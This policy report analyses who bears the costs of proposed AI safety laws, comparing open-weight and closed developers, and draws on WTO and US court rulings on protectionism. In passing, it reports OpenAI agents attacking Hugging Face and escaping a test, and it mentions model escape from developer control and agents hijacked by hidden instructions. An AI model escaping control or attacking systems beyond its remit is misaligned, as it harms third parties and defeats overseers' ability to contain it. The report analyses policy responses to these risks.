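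That total includes later "substantial modification" as well as the original training. Suppose an open-weight developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a startup uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to adapt it. The startup's version is over the threshold, although somebody else did most of the computing. Whether the startup owes a frontier developer's duties would depend on how a regulator reads "trained". California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, stated explicitly that a modified version of a covered model became a new covered model only if the modification took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

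*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) favors regulating companies over regulating models. It argues that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, partly because it spent longer thinking about each question. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a count that excludes thinking time.

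Even the computation total is open to dispute, because training runs fail and restart, and one model may generate the data that trains another. If California counts this extra computation and New York doesn't, the same model could fall under California's law but not New York's. Companies would also have a reason to keep their official totals just below the threshold, and regulators would then have to spend time checking them.

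Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research to develop broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Officials can track a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and startups stay exempt. A rule for companies can also address dangers that don't come from a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging internal systems or a thief stealing a valuable algorithm.

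This approach suits the problem of weak security at large laboratories, which have the most to steal. It does less about open weights, because a company that spent $100 million on a single dangerous release would have no obligations under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other kinds of regulation have a role, and a separate rule for publishing dangerous models could cover such releases.

A rule with a size trigger can still cover small companies. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require Congress to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. Smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Her framework doesn't define "AI company", so nobody can yet say how many firms would have to apply.

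### Conduct and measured danger

If a rule is triggered by what a company does, the company can avoid it by acting differently. Amodei's outline of 30 November includes a rule of this kind. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. The wait would burden companies that already have such models, including Anthropic, and a competitor several months behind could use it to catch up.

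The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would let CAISI, the government testing centre, limit how quickly a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Proposals released by Newsom's office on 18 November would give California a similar power to cap the use of AI to build its successors.

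A rule triggered by a developer's conduct isn't automatically fair. Publishing weights is conduct, and a developer that keeps its weights private can propose strict rules for publishing without being restricted by them. Such rules are easier to defend when they apply only to models that could do serious harm.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026. Most of the body's money would likely come from industry. It would test models on a set of benchmarks it chose, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment worked well, frontier models would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States. The rule could cover open and closed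 models from any country, but models below the thresholds would be exempt.

Benchmarks measure ability, which is related to danger but not the same. A general model might score well but contain no useful information about pathogens, while a specialised biology model might do badly on most of the tests and still be dangerous.

Hassabis also wants the body to update the benchmarks regularly to keep pace with the technology. If this means raising the threshold as the best models improve, an open-weight model six months behind them could be exempt, even though a closed model with the same abilities had to pass the assessment half a year earlier. Google and the other leaders would then carry more of the burden than the followers, including those that release open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Keeping a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities alongside the moving one would avoid this.

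Ball and Ramakrishnan see a different problem with triggers that refer directly to danger. If finding a danger brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Outside testers could look instead, but they would need to examine models not yet known to be dangerous. The law therefore needs an easy way to choose which models they test, and size may be good enough for that.

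Anthropic's draft bill separates the question of which developers it covers from the question of which models the government can block. Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside reviews. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon do over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A large company with a harmless model would pay for the reviews but could still sell the model.

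### A worked example

Suppose Congress is choosing between two rules that would affect four companies. Two of the companies, a large closed developer and a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights, have models that, without safeguards, would give serious help with a biological weapon. The other two, a large American developer and a startup, both publish their weights, but their models are harmless.

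The costs in this example are invented, and the table gives them in millions of dollars. Under the openness trigger, everyone who publishes weights pays $5 million for a full examination. Under the test-result trigger, every developer pays $200,000 for a quick screening, and only those with a dangerous result pay for the full examination. To make its model acceptable, a closed developer can then add filters and monitoring for $10 million, while an open-weight developer has to retrain its model for $40 million.

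| Company | Model | Openness trigger | Test-result trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed developer | Closed, dangerous | 0 | 15.2 |
| Large open-weight developer | Open, harmless | 5 | 0.2 |
| Startup | Open, harmless | 5 | 0.2 |
| Foreign laboratory | Open, dangerous | 45 | 45.2 |

The foreign laboratory, the closed developer's most dangerous competitor, pays about the same under either rule, so a critic who looked only at that laboratory would see no difference between the rules. But the startup pays 25 times as much under the openness trigger, even though its model would hurt nobody, and $5 million might be more than it earns in a year.

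If its next model turned out to be dangerous, the American open-weight developer would pay $45.2 million under the test-result trigger, about three times as much as the closed developer. The closed developer might welcome this difference, but the burden would still be risk-targeted, because the difference would come from the model's danger and from the fact that filters on a server don't protect downloaded copies.

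Now suppose the foreign laboratory has no American office or assets and ignores the law. Under the openness trigger, the two harmless American companies pay the whole $10 million, and neither dangerous model gets any safer. Under the test-result trigger, the closed developer pays $15.2 million out of $15.6 million, or 97%. If it proposed that rule, it would pay most of the cost while its foreign rival paid nothing. Kennard's model suggests that it would also lose sales to that rival.

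A proposer in this position might ask Congress to keep models that fail out of the American market, as Hassabis's plan eventually would. The foreign laboratory would then have a reason to comply if it wanted American customers. American cloud companies would stop offering a model that failed, and most businesses would stop using it, but someone planning an attack could still download it from a foreign website. The ban could therefore cost the laboratory much of its American revenue while removing only part of the danger. It would better protect honest customers, who might otherwise give the model access to their email and fall victim to hidden instructions.

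### Duties that only a closed developer can meet

Once other people have copies of an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it, monitor its use or ban users. A law that required every developer to be able to do these things would in practice ban open-weight releases, even though the same requirement applied to everyone.

SB 1047 caused a long argument by requiring developers of covered models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Supporters of open models feared that this would make releasing weights illegal. The final text limited the duty to models and modified versions that the developer controlled. A company that had published its weights would have had to be able to shut down its own copies, but not other people's.

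The amended bill still gave open-weight developers a reason to be careful. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe its other main duties as submitting a safety plan and taking reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. An open-weight developer could do both before publishing. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

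The state's new recommendations would bring back the shutdown duty. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The effect on open-weight developers will depend on whether the law again covers only the copies they control.

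For some dangers, a shutdown duty with that limit is enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working for OpenAI, their developer, so OpenAI could move to contain them itself. An open-weight developer could meet the same duty for agents it runs. If a cloud company runs the model for its customers, the law can require that company to be able to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, takes roughly this approach by covering operators that offer large systems to others.

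This wouldn't help against a person who runs a downloaded model at home to design a pathogen. If regulators allow a closed model with dangerous abilities only because its developer can filter it, monitor its users and withdraw it, they can consistently refuse to let anyone publish a model with the same abilities. The rule should still let an open-weight developer show that its model lacks the dangerous ability even after users have removed its refusals, because nobody would need to recall such a model.

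Other purposes need less demanding duties. If a regulator wants to learn about accidents, it can require developers to report those they know about and ask hosting companies and large users to report the rest, without needing a log of every conversation. If the regulator is worried about a flaw that lets outsiders hijack an agent, an open-weight developer can publish a corrected version and warn its users. Most honest users would install it, since the flaw puts them at risk.

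Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by specifying the result they want and letting companies choose the method. Suppose the law forbids any release that gives a member of the public serious help with a biological weapon. A closed developer could comply by using filters, and an open-weight developer might be able to comply by removing the relevant material from its training data. If that doesn't work, the open-weight developer will have to keep its weights private, but because of the biological weapons risk the law is meant to address.

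### What tests and delays cost

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Even if everyone pays the same testing fee, a company that has to hire its first compliance lawyer pays more in total.

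Two versions of a Massachusetts bill differ mainly in how much of this work they require. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic endorsed a version that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the results. That version would let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements.

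Anthropic and OpenAI could easily afford a test every six months, so the difference between the versions matters most to smaller companies and the public. Repeated tests are also more useful for closed models, because an open-weight developer can't recall a model that fails a later test. An early warning might still help defenders, though.

Delays also affect who bears the burden of a rule. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a covered model. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. MeriTalk reports that they could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline, which limits how long a slow agency could hold them up. If the review took the full 60 days, a model that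 would otherwise sell for 30 weeks would lose 29% of that time.

The NSA would also review a model again after any substantial modification. This could burden closed developers more than open-weight ones. A company that substantially changes its service every month might spend most of the year under review, while one that publishes new weights twice a year would face two reviews. But lawmakers also have to decide whether outsiders who modify those weights need a review. Requiring one from everyone who adapts a model would burden thousands of small firms, but if all of them were exempt, a company could train a harmless model to be dangerous without any review.

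Under this bill, the government would do the testing itself. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations. If taxpayers fund the tests, a small developer mainly loses time. If the developer has to hire the tester, it also loses money, and the tester has a reason to keep its customer happy.

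### Exemptions for open models

The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on developers who release their models openly. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts a provider from this if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

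The exemption disappears if the model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the European Commission can designate smaller models that it considers risky. A provider of a systemic-risk model has to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, even if its weights are public. Openness therefore reduces a provider's obligations mainly for smaller models, which fits the evidence on open weights fairly well, although computation is a crude way to identify dangerous models.

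The value of the exemption depends on the definition of "open". *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU denies it to open-source products that make money, while under Singapore's framework developers should provide everything needed to retrain the model, including the data. Many companies call a model open when they publish the weights but restrict commercial use. A strict definition would give these companies the same duties as closed developers, even though their weights pose the same danger as anyone else's.

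Qiu and colleagues also model how a developer reacts to such an exemption. A regulator sets a required degree of openness, θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer that falls short of it has to bear an extra regulatory cost, *p*. The developer decides how open to make its model, and a second company, the specialist, then improves the model for a particular use. Opening the model saves the developer some running costs and improves its reputation, but it has to spend more on preparing the release and gives up revenue from selling access. If the only alternative is to keep the model closed, it opens the model when

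$$p \geq \theta\,[\alpha_0 + (\delta - \epsilon - c)\,\alpha_1]$$

Here α₀ is the model's quality at the start and α₁ is its quality after the specialist has worked on it. The developer's share of the revenue from a closed model is δ, the gain in reputation from opening the model is ε, and the running cost is *c*.

Suppose that δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and *c* is 0.05, and ignore any improvement by the specialist. For a model of quality 1, the bracket comes to 1.35. If the law requires openness of 0.2, the developer will open the model to avoid any regulatory cost above 0.27, so a cost of 0.3 is enough. If the law requires 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.54, so the developer keeps the model closed and pays the 0.3. For a model of quality 5, the threshold is 1.35 even under the lower requirement. The developer of a very good model therefore pays the regulatory cost as an ordinary expense and keeps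 selling access.

The rule's effects can vary widely with the quality of the model. If the model is weak, both companies can gain, because the specialist improves it enough to increase the revenue they share. If the model is stronger, the rule can move money from the developer to the specialist. If the requirement is too strict, the developer pays and keeps its model closed, so the rule doesn't increase openness. In extreme cases, the developer withdraws from the market. Qiu and colleagues recommend adjusting the regulatory cost to features such as the model's performance.

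Their model helps explain who pays for an openness exemption, but not whether the law should have one. It assumes that more openness and better performance are generally good, and it leaves out the risk of misuse. Someone worried about that risk might be relieved that the strongest AI models stay closed. The paper's model also has only one developer, so it can't show whether the exemption would help an open-weight company take customers from a closed rival.

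Exemptions unrelated to openness can also leave out the danger that prompted a law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

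The same bill applies only if training the system cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator earned at least $500 million from it the year before. This exempts small companies, but it might also exempt a powerful system in its first year on sale, when it has no revenue from the year before. A laboratory that published its weights for free could also be exempt, unless somebody else earned at least $500 million by running the model.

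### Enforcement

A company's costs also depend on who has to act when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. Hashim and colleagues explain that the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. If the regulator is slow, the developer waits and the public is protected in the meantime. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The developer could keep selling it while the government prepared its case, and the public would carry the risk.

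Halting a model after release is less effective when its weights are open. A judge who halts a closed model after a week can stop most of the further harm, but by then thousands of people may have copied an open-weight one. A regulator that could halt models only slowly would therefore prevent less harm from open-weight models than from closed ones, even under a rule that treated them identically. Requiring approval before release would address the danger from both more evenly, although it would burden developers of harmless models more.

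Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". An order on internal use could apply to a company whose agents had escaped from a test, even if it had never sold the model. According to Hashim and colleagues, FRONTIER is nevertheless the least prescriptive of the three leading bills, because it has no binding federal safety standards.

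The same fine can also be a heavier burden on a smaller company. The Kill Switch Act sets penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. At $2 million a day, a year of violations would cost $730 million. That is more than the entire revenue of a company that earned $500 million from its system that year, but only about 1.5% of revenue for one that earned $50 billion. The smaller company has far more reason to obey, unless regulators are willing to use the higher penalty against the larger one.

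The SAFE AI Act would add liability for harm that a developer's models do to third parties through unintended actions. This gives a careless developer a reason to test even if no inspector visits. If the liability extends to copies of an open-weight model that other people run, the developer could owe damages for thousands of systems it can't see or stop, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. Limiting the liability to harm that the developer could have foreseen and prevented before release would leave it responsible for its own decisions.

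State laws add further costs. None of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer could face a federal regulator and several state ones. A large company can afford a separate legal team for California, while a startup would probably have to follow the strictest law everywhere. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That would save money for every developer that sells nationwide, but people in states with stronger laws would lose some protection.

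Until a law takes effect, only the companies that comply voluntarily bear its costs. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, before he introduced MONITOR, that Congress should require independent monitors at all AI companies. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Open-weight models have followed the best closed ones so closely that downloadable equivalents of today's most capable closed models could be available well before the first government evaluator arrived.

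## How courts and trade tribunals tell protection from protectionism

Judges have faced a version of the problem that AI bills raise for decades. A government passes a safety rule that mostly burdens outsiders, who complain that safety is a pretext. The judges must then decide whether the rule protects people from a danger or protects local producers from competition (*protectionism*). They have seldom needed to establish anyone's motive. In most of the cases below, they compared how the rule treated two groups with the danger each group posed.

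The best-developed tests come from world trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to treat imported products less favourably than "like" domestic ones. A government may depart from this promise when necessary to protect life or health, as long as it doesn't discriminate arbitrarily or use health as a pretext for restricting trade. A standing tribunal called the Appellate Body heard appeals in these disputes until the end of 2019, when it no longer had enough members.

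### A hazard can make two products different

France banned asbestos from January 1997. Canada, which mined and exported chrysotile, the most common kind, complained that the ban favoured three substitutes: PVA (a synthetic fibre), cellulose and glass. Manufacturers could put any of these fibres into cement, so Canada argued that they were "like" products and that France had to treat them alike. The WTO panel that first heard the case agreed that they were "like" products, because it looked mainly at the fibres' uses and refused to consider their effect on health. It still upheld the ban under the exception for health.

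In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body reversed the finding on likeness. It compares products by their physical properties, uses, consumers' tastes and customs classification, and it held that chrysotile's ability to cause cancer was a defining physical property. International bodies had recognised the danger since 1977, and the experts in the case said that the cancers killed nearly everyone who developed them. The hazard would probably also affect demand, since manufacturers have to worry that customers will refuse to buy a carcinogen or sue after buying one. Given this difference, Canada had a heavy burden to show that the fibres still competed closely. It offered no evidence about buyers' preferences, which it considered irrelevant, and it lost.

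One of the judges wanted to go further and declare the fibres "unlike" regardless of what buyers thought. He found it hard to imagine market evidence that could outweigh a deadly difference between two products. His colleagues declined, because they saw likeness as fundamentally a question about competition. Their approach works well for asbestos, which harms the people who handle it, but less well for products that endanger other people. Someone who downloads an AI model may not care that it could help somebody else make a weapon, so the danger might have no effect on demand.

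The Appellate Body also agreed that France's ban would have qualified for the health exception. Canada had proposed a lighter rule, "controlled use", which would let people keep working with asbestos if they followed safe practices. The evidence suggested that this was least likely to work for builders and home improvers, the main users of asbestos cement. Even careful practice could leave a significant risk. The judges accepted that France could choose to halt the spread of asbestos disease.

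They also didn't require France to quantify the risk, and they let it rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. France could allow substitutes that weren't entirely safe, because they were less dangerous than asbestos.

### The exemption for menthol

In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with a distinctive flavour, such as clove, to reduce smoking among young people. The ban didn't apply to menthol. Almost all the clove cigarettes that America imported came from Indonesia, while menthol cigarettes had about 26% of the American market and were mostly made domestically. Indonesia complained to the WTO.

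The WTO Appellate Body ruled in 2012, in two steps. It first asked whether clove and menthol cigarettes competed, and found that they did. The lower panel had decided this partly by considering the law's health purpose. The Appellate Body rejected that method because a law can have several purposes, and a tribunal would have to choose among them. Comparing products by the law's purpose could also leave out some of the competitors whose treatment the tribunal was supposed to compare.

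The judges then asked why the burden fell on Indonesia, since an uneven burden alone wasn't enough to condemn the law. They would have accepted the unevenness if it came "exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction". To find out, they examined the law's design and how it worked in practice, including whether it was even-handed. This procedure treats who bears the burden and why as separate questions, which the cost-incidence test conflates.

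The American law failed at the second step. Flavoured cigarettes appeal to beginners because the flavour hides the harshness of tobacco, and menthol does this just as clove does. The United States defended the menthol exemption by predicting that a ban would leave millions of smokers with withdrawal symptoms, straining the health system, and would create a black market. The judges were unconvinced because smokers are addicted to nicotine, and menthol smokers could still have bought ordinary cigarettes. The Congressional Research Service (2012), which advises American legislators, explains that the case involved *de facto* discrimination, meaning that the law discriminated in its effects without mentioning where a cigarette came from.

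Indonesia also argued that the menthol exemption was a political compromise with the American tobacco industry. The Appellate Body recorded this claim but didn't need to decide whether it was true. The law would have failed even if Congress had passed it only out of concern for teenagers, because the domestic product had the same feature that justified banning the imported one.

The United States could have ended the discrimination by banning menthol cigarettes too. That would have done nothing for Indonesia's exporters but might have done a lot for public health. A finding that a rule is discriminatory therefore doesn't show that the burden on outsiders was excessive, since the burden on insiders may have been too light. The two governments settled in 2014, and the clove ban stayed in place.

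### Matching the duty to the danger

In the eastern tropical Pacific, schools of tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Mexican boats catch the tuna by chasing the dolphins and surrounding them with a net, which is called "setting on dolphins". American law denies the "dolphin-safe" label to any tuna caught this way, even when no dolphin dies. Mexico could still sell its tuna in the United States without the label, but the label was commercially valuable. Mexico's fleet fished almost exclusively by setting on dolphins.

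In its first ruling, in 2012, the Appellate Body accepted that the method was particularly harmful. The chase can exhaust dolphins and separate mothers from calves, and observers on the boat may not see this harm. But the Appellate Body found that America had neglected dolphins elsewhere, because boats using other methods in other waters could get the label without anyone certifying that no dolphins had died. The burden on Mexico might have been fair if the law had also dealt with those deaths.

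The judges found the law wasn't calibrated, because the differences between its duties didn't match the differences in danger. Suppose one fishing method kills 50 dolphins in 1,000 trips and another kills two. A government can require independent observers on boats that use the first method and not on boats that use the second. But if a third method also kills 50 and the rule requires no observer for it, the rule isn't calibrated, even though the duty on the first group is acceptable.

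The United States changed its rules in 2013 to require captains in other fisheries to certify that no dolphins had been killed or seriously injured. Mexico challenged the new version and won again in 2015, partly because the provisions for tightening the rules in other dangerous fisheries had gaps. The United States changed the rules again in 2016.

Under the resulting system, as the WTO Appellate Body (2018) describes it, tuna can't carry the label if it was caught by setting nets around dolphins anywhere in the world, or with large driftnets on the high seas. Other tuna can carry it if no dolphin was killed or seriously injured in the catch, but the proof required depends on the fishery. Large net boats in the eastern tropical Pacific need certificates from both the captain and an approved observer. Elsewhere the captain's certificate is normally enough, though the requirements can become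 stricter if a fishery turns out to be more dangerous to dolphins.

Mexico objected that this comparison left out the risk of inaccurate labels, since a captain with no observer on board might miss a dead dolphin or lie about it. In its conclusions, the WTO Appellate Body focused on the danger to dolphins. It said the relevant distinctions were between setting on dolphins and other fishing methods, and between the large net boats in the eastern tropical Pacific and all other fisheries. It rejected Mexico's appeal, which left the American rules in place after ten years of litigation.

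I find the outcome reasonable but less clear-cut than the asbestos ruling. Both countries belonged to an international programme that had helped to reduce observed dolphin deaths dramatically, and it counted tuna as dolphin-safe if no dolphin was killed or seriously injured in the catch. In 1997 Congress had moved towards the same standard, subject to research on the effects of the chase. In 2002 the Secretary of Commerce found too little evidence of significant harm to the depleted dolphin populations, but American courts overturned his decision as arbitrary, and the stricter standard returned. A Mexican boat that had killed no dolphins could therefore meet the international standard but not the American one, and how fair that was depended on disputed evidence about harm that observers couldn't see.

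### Other ways to save a turtle

Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets unless the net has an escape hatch, called a turtle excluder device. The United States required its own shrimp boats to use these devices and barred shrimp from countries that didn't protect turtles comparably. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled for them.

The judges accepted that turtles needed protection but objected to how American officials applied the law. The officials expected other governments to adopt essentially the American programme, without considering whether something else would work in those countries' waters. They turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boats that caught it used the approved device. They also negotiated seriously with countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic, which got three years to adapt, while the four complainants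 got about four months.

The United States then revised its guidelines to accept any programme comparable in effectiveness to its own. Malaysia challenged the revised version and lost in 2001. Importers still had to protect turtles, and some still paid more than American boats did, but they could choose the method. An AI law modelled on the revised guidelines, rather than the earlier ones, would accept any safeguard shown to work instead of making every developer install filters on its own servers.

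### What American courts add

American states can discriminate against one another's businesses much as countries do. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred that states may not interfere with that commerce too much, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, divide this doctrine into three limits. A state may not discriminate against outsiders to favour its own businesses, impose burdens on interstate commerce that are clearly excessive compared with the local benefits, or regulate conduct outside its borders. They published the essay with Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, and argue that several state AI bills go too far. But they acknowledge that few recent AI proposals explicitly discriminate against companies from other states.

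*Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978) is the leading case on burdens that fall entirely on outsiders. After evidence emerged that oil companies had favoured the filling stations they ran themselves during the 1973 petrol shortage, Maryland banned producers and refiners from operating stations in the state. No company produced or refined oil in Maryland, so the ban applied only to companies from elsewhere, and most of the remaining stations belonged to local dealers. The Supreme Court upheld the law. It reasoned that independent dealers from other states could still open stations in Maryland and compete on equal terms, and that a burden on some interstate companies doesn't by itself establish discrimination. Justice Harry Blackmun disagreed because he thought the law protected local dealers from their most serious outside competitors.

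A year earlier, in *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission*, the Court had struck down a North Carolina law that allowed closed apple crates to carry only the federal grade or no grade at all. Washington, the country's largest apple producer, had its own grading system, which was at least as strict as the federal one and trusted by buyers. Under the law, Washington's growers had to remove their grades from crates bound for North Carolina, repack the apples or stop selling there. North Carolina's growers had no such grading system, so they did not face these burdens.

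North Carolina said the law protected shoppers from confusion, but it let sellers leave the grade off, which told shoppers less, and most shoppers never saw the crates. The Court held that once the challengers had shown discrimination in practice, the state had to prove that the law had real local benefits that a less discriminatory rule would not provide. North Carolina could, for example, have banned only the state grades that were worse than the federal one.

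When Washington's growers asked for an exemption, North Carolina's agriculture commissioner wrote back that he would first want the opinion of the state's own apple producers, who were mainly responsible for the law. The Court mentioned this letter but said it didn't need to find a protectionist motive. The law would have failed even without the letter, because it did almost nothing for shoppers and took away an advantage Washington's growers had earned.

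In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law against selling pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, although nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. Perault and Ramaswamy emphasise that farmers could convert all their farms, convert some of them to supply California, or stop selling there. They argue that a small AI developer has fewer choices. A developer that publishes its model's weights can forbid people in New York to use them, but it has no practical way to enforce this. That is a fair point about the burden on developers, but if the model is dangerous, the developer's inability to keep it out of New York also means that New Yorkers can't avoid the danger.

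Sometimes the law does make motive decisive. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation* (1977), a Chicago suburb refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids intentional racial discrimination, so the Court needed a way to find a purpose that officials might hide. It listed several kinds of evidence:

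- how unevenly the decision affects different groups
- the historical background, especially earlier discriminatory acts
- the sequence of events that led to the decision
- departures from the usual procedure
- departures from the considerations that usually decide such cases
- statements, minutes and reports from the time

The developers lost because the land had been zoned for single-family houses since 1959, and the village had followed its normal procedure and applied a zoning policy that predated the application. The Court said the challengers didn't have to prove that race was the village's only reason, but the village could still win by showing that it would have made the same decision even if race had played no part. A similar test for a company is to ask which of its proposals it would still support if they didn't hurt its competitors.

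### Six questions to ask about a rule

These cases suggest six questions about a safety rule whose costs fall mainly on the proposer's rivals:

1. Is the same danger treated alike when the proposer poses it?
2. Does the duty grow with the measured danger?
3. Does independent evidence show that the danger differs?
4. Can a rival escape the burden by removing the danger?
5. Would a lighter rule work as well?
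6. What does the record of the rule's making show?

The list is this report's own synthesis, and no court applies it as a single test. Each question can also mislead, making a protectionist rule look sound or a sound rule look protectionist.

The ruling in the clove case depended on whether the law treated products that pose the same danger equally. A protectionist can pass this test by regulating a danger that only its rivals pose. If Blackmun was right about Maryland, the state's law is an example, since it would have applied to a local refiner if there had been one. Requiring equal treatment can also eliminate a rule that does some good. Suppose that clove cigarettes lead 1,000 teenagers a year to start smoking and menthol cigarettes lead 20,000, but Congress has the votes to ban only clove. The ban is unfair to Indonesia, but repealing it would put clove cigarettes back in shops while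 menthol cigarettes stayed on sale.

Calibration depends on which danger people choose to measure. Many tuna boats elsewhere set their nets around floating objects, which is safer for dolphins but catches more sharks and young tuna. A country whose own fleet fished this way could write a rule that was calibrated to dolphin deaths but ignored sharks. It is also a mistake to demand fine gradations when nobody can measure the danger well enough to draw them. Scientists had found no level of exposure to chrysotile asbestos that was free of cancer risk, so France had good reason to ban nearly all of it without varying the rule by product.

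Independent evidence is most useful when the investigators have looked at everyone. If a government laboratory tests only imported toys for lead, its evidence against the importers may be accurate and independent, but a domestic toymaker using the same paint will appear safe. Evidence can also arrive too late. Chemists warned about CFCs about a decade before damage to the ozone layer was confirmed, and a critic who insisted on confirmation would have rejected restrictions until then. The WTO's judges partly avoid this error by letting governments act on a respected minority scientific opinion.

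The question about escape comes from the shrimp rulings. A rule can formally offer a way to comply that is useless to competitors. If the proposer owns the only patent on a safety device, its rivals can comply only by paying whatever it charges, even though the rule would accept any device that works. In other cases, rivals can't comply because nobody can remove the danger. The French asbestos ban left Canadian mines no way to comply because they couldn't produce chrysotile that didn't cause cancer, which was no sign of prejudice against Canada.

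Whether a lighter rule would work as well depends on what the rule is supposed to achieve. A government that announces a goal of zero risk can reject every alternative that leaves some risk, even one that prevents 99 deaths out of 100 at a tenth of the cost. A protectionist therefore has a reason to set an extreme goal. But the fairest comparison is between the rules as people would follow them, because a lighter rule can look better in argument than it would be in practice. Controlled use of asbestos, for example, might have seemed adequate to a judge who assumed that every builder would wear a mask and every home improver would read the instructions.

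The record of how a rule was made can expose protectionism, as North Carolina's letter did, but careful people don't write such letters. A company can lobby in private and use only the language of safety in public, so outsiders can't learn its motives from a clean record. The record can also make a good rule look bad, because laws need votes and some may come from legislators who care mostly about jobs in their districts. A ban on lead paint is justified because lead is poisonous, even if a senator boasts that the ban will help a local factory that makes unleaded paint.

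When an answer looks bad, an outsider should ask whether the danger itself explains it, rather than add up the answers into a score. France's asbestos ban graded its duties only crudely and gave miners no way to comply, but it was sound because the fibre was deadly and no lighter rule would have stopped the deaths. The clove ban was also aimed at a real danger, but the exemption for menthol was enough to make it discriminatory, because the danger couldn't explain that exemption.

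### Where the comparison with companies breaks down

In these cases, courts and tribunals judge governments, which have promised or are constitutionally required to treat outsiders fairly. A company has made no such promise to its competitors. Trade law also protects people based on where they come from. If a Californian company that sells closed models persuades Congress to restrict another Californian company's open-weight models, the second company can't complain to the WTO, and the constitutional limits on protectionist state laws don't apply to Congress. The company might have other constitutional objections.

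The trade rulings are an imperfect guide to AI rules, even for foreign developers. The treaties behind the asbestos, tobacco, tuna and shrimp cases cover trade in goods, and it isn't settled whether downloaded model weights count as goods. A government can also invoke WTO law's separate exception for national security.

Courts also allow legislatures a margin for error that a reader of a bill doesn't have to allow its proposer. Canada had to prove that the fibres were alike, and its failure to supply evidence counted against it. A legislator considering a company's draft can reasonably reverse the burden of proof and ask the company to show that its rivals are more dangerous. The company probably knows more about its own models than anyone else, and rejecting a draft doesn't overturn a law passed by an elected government.

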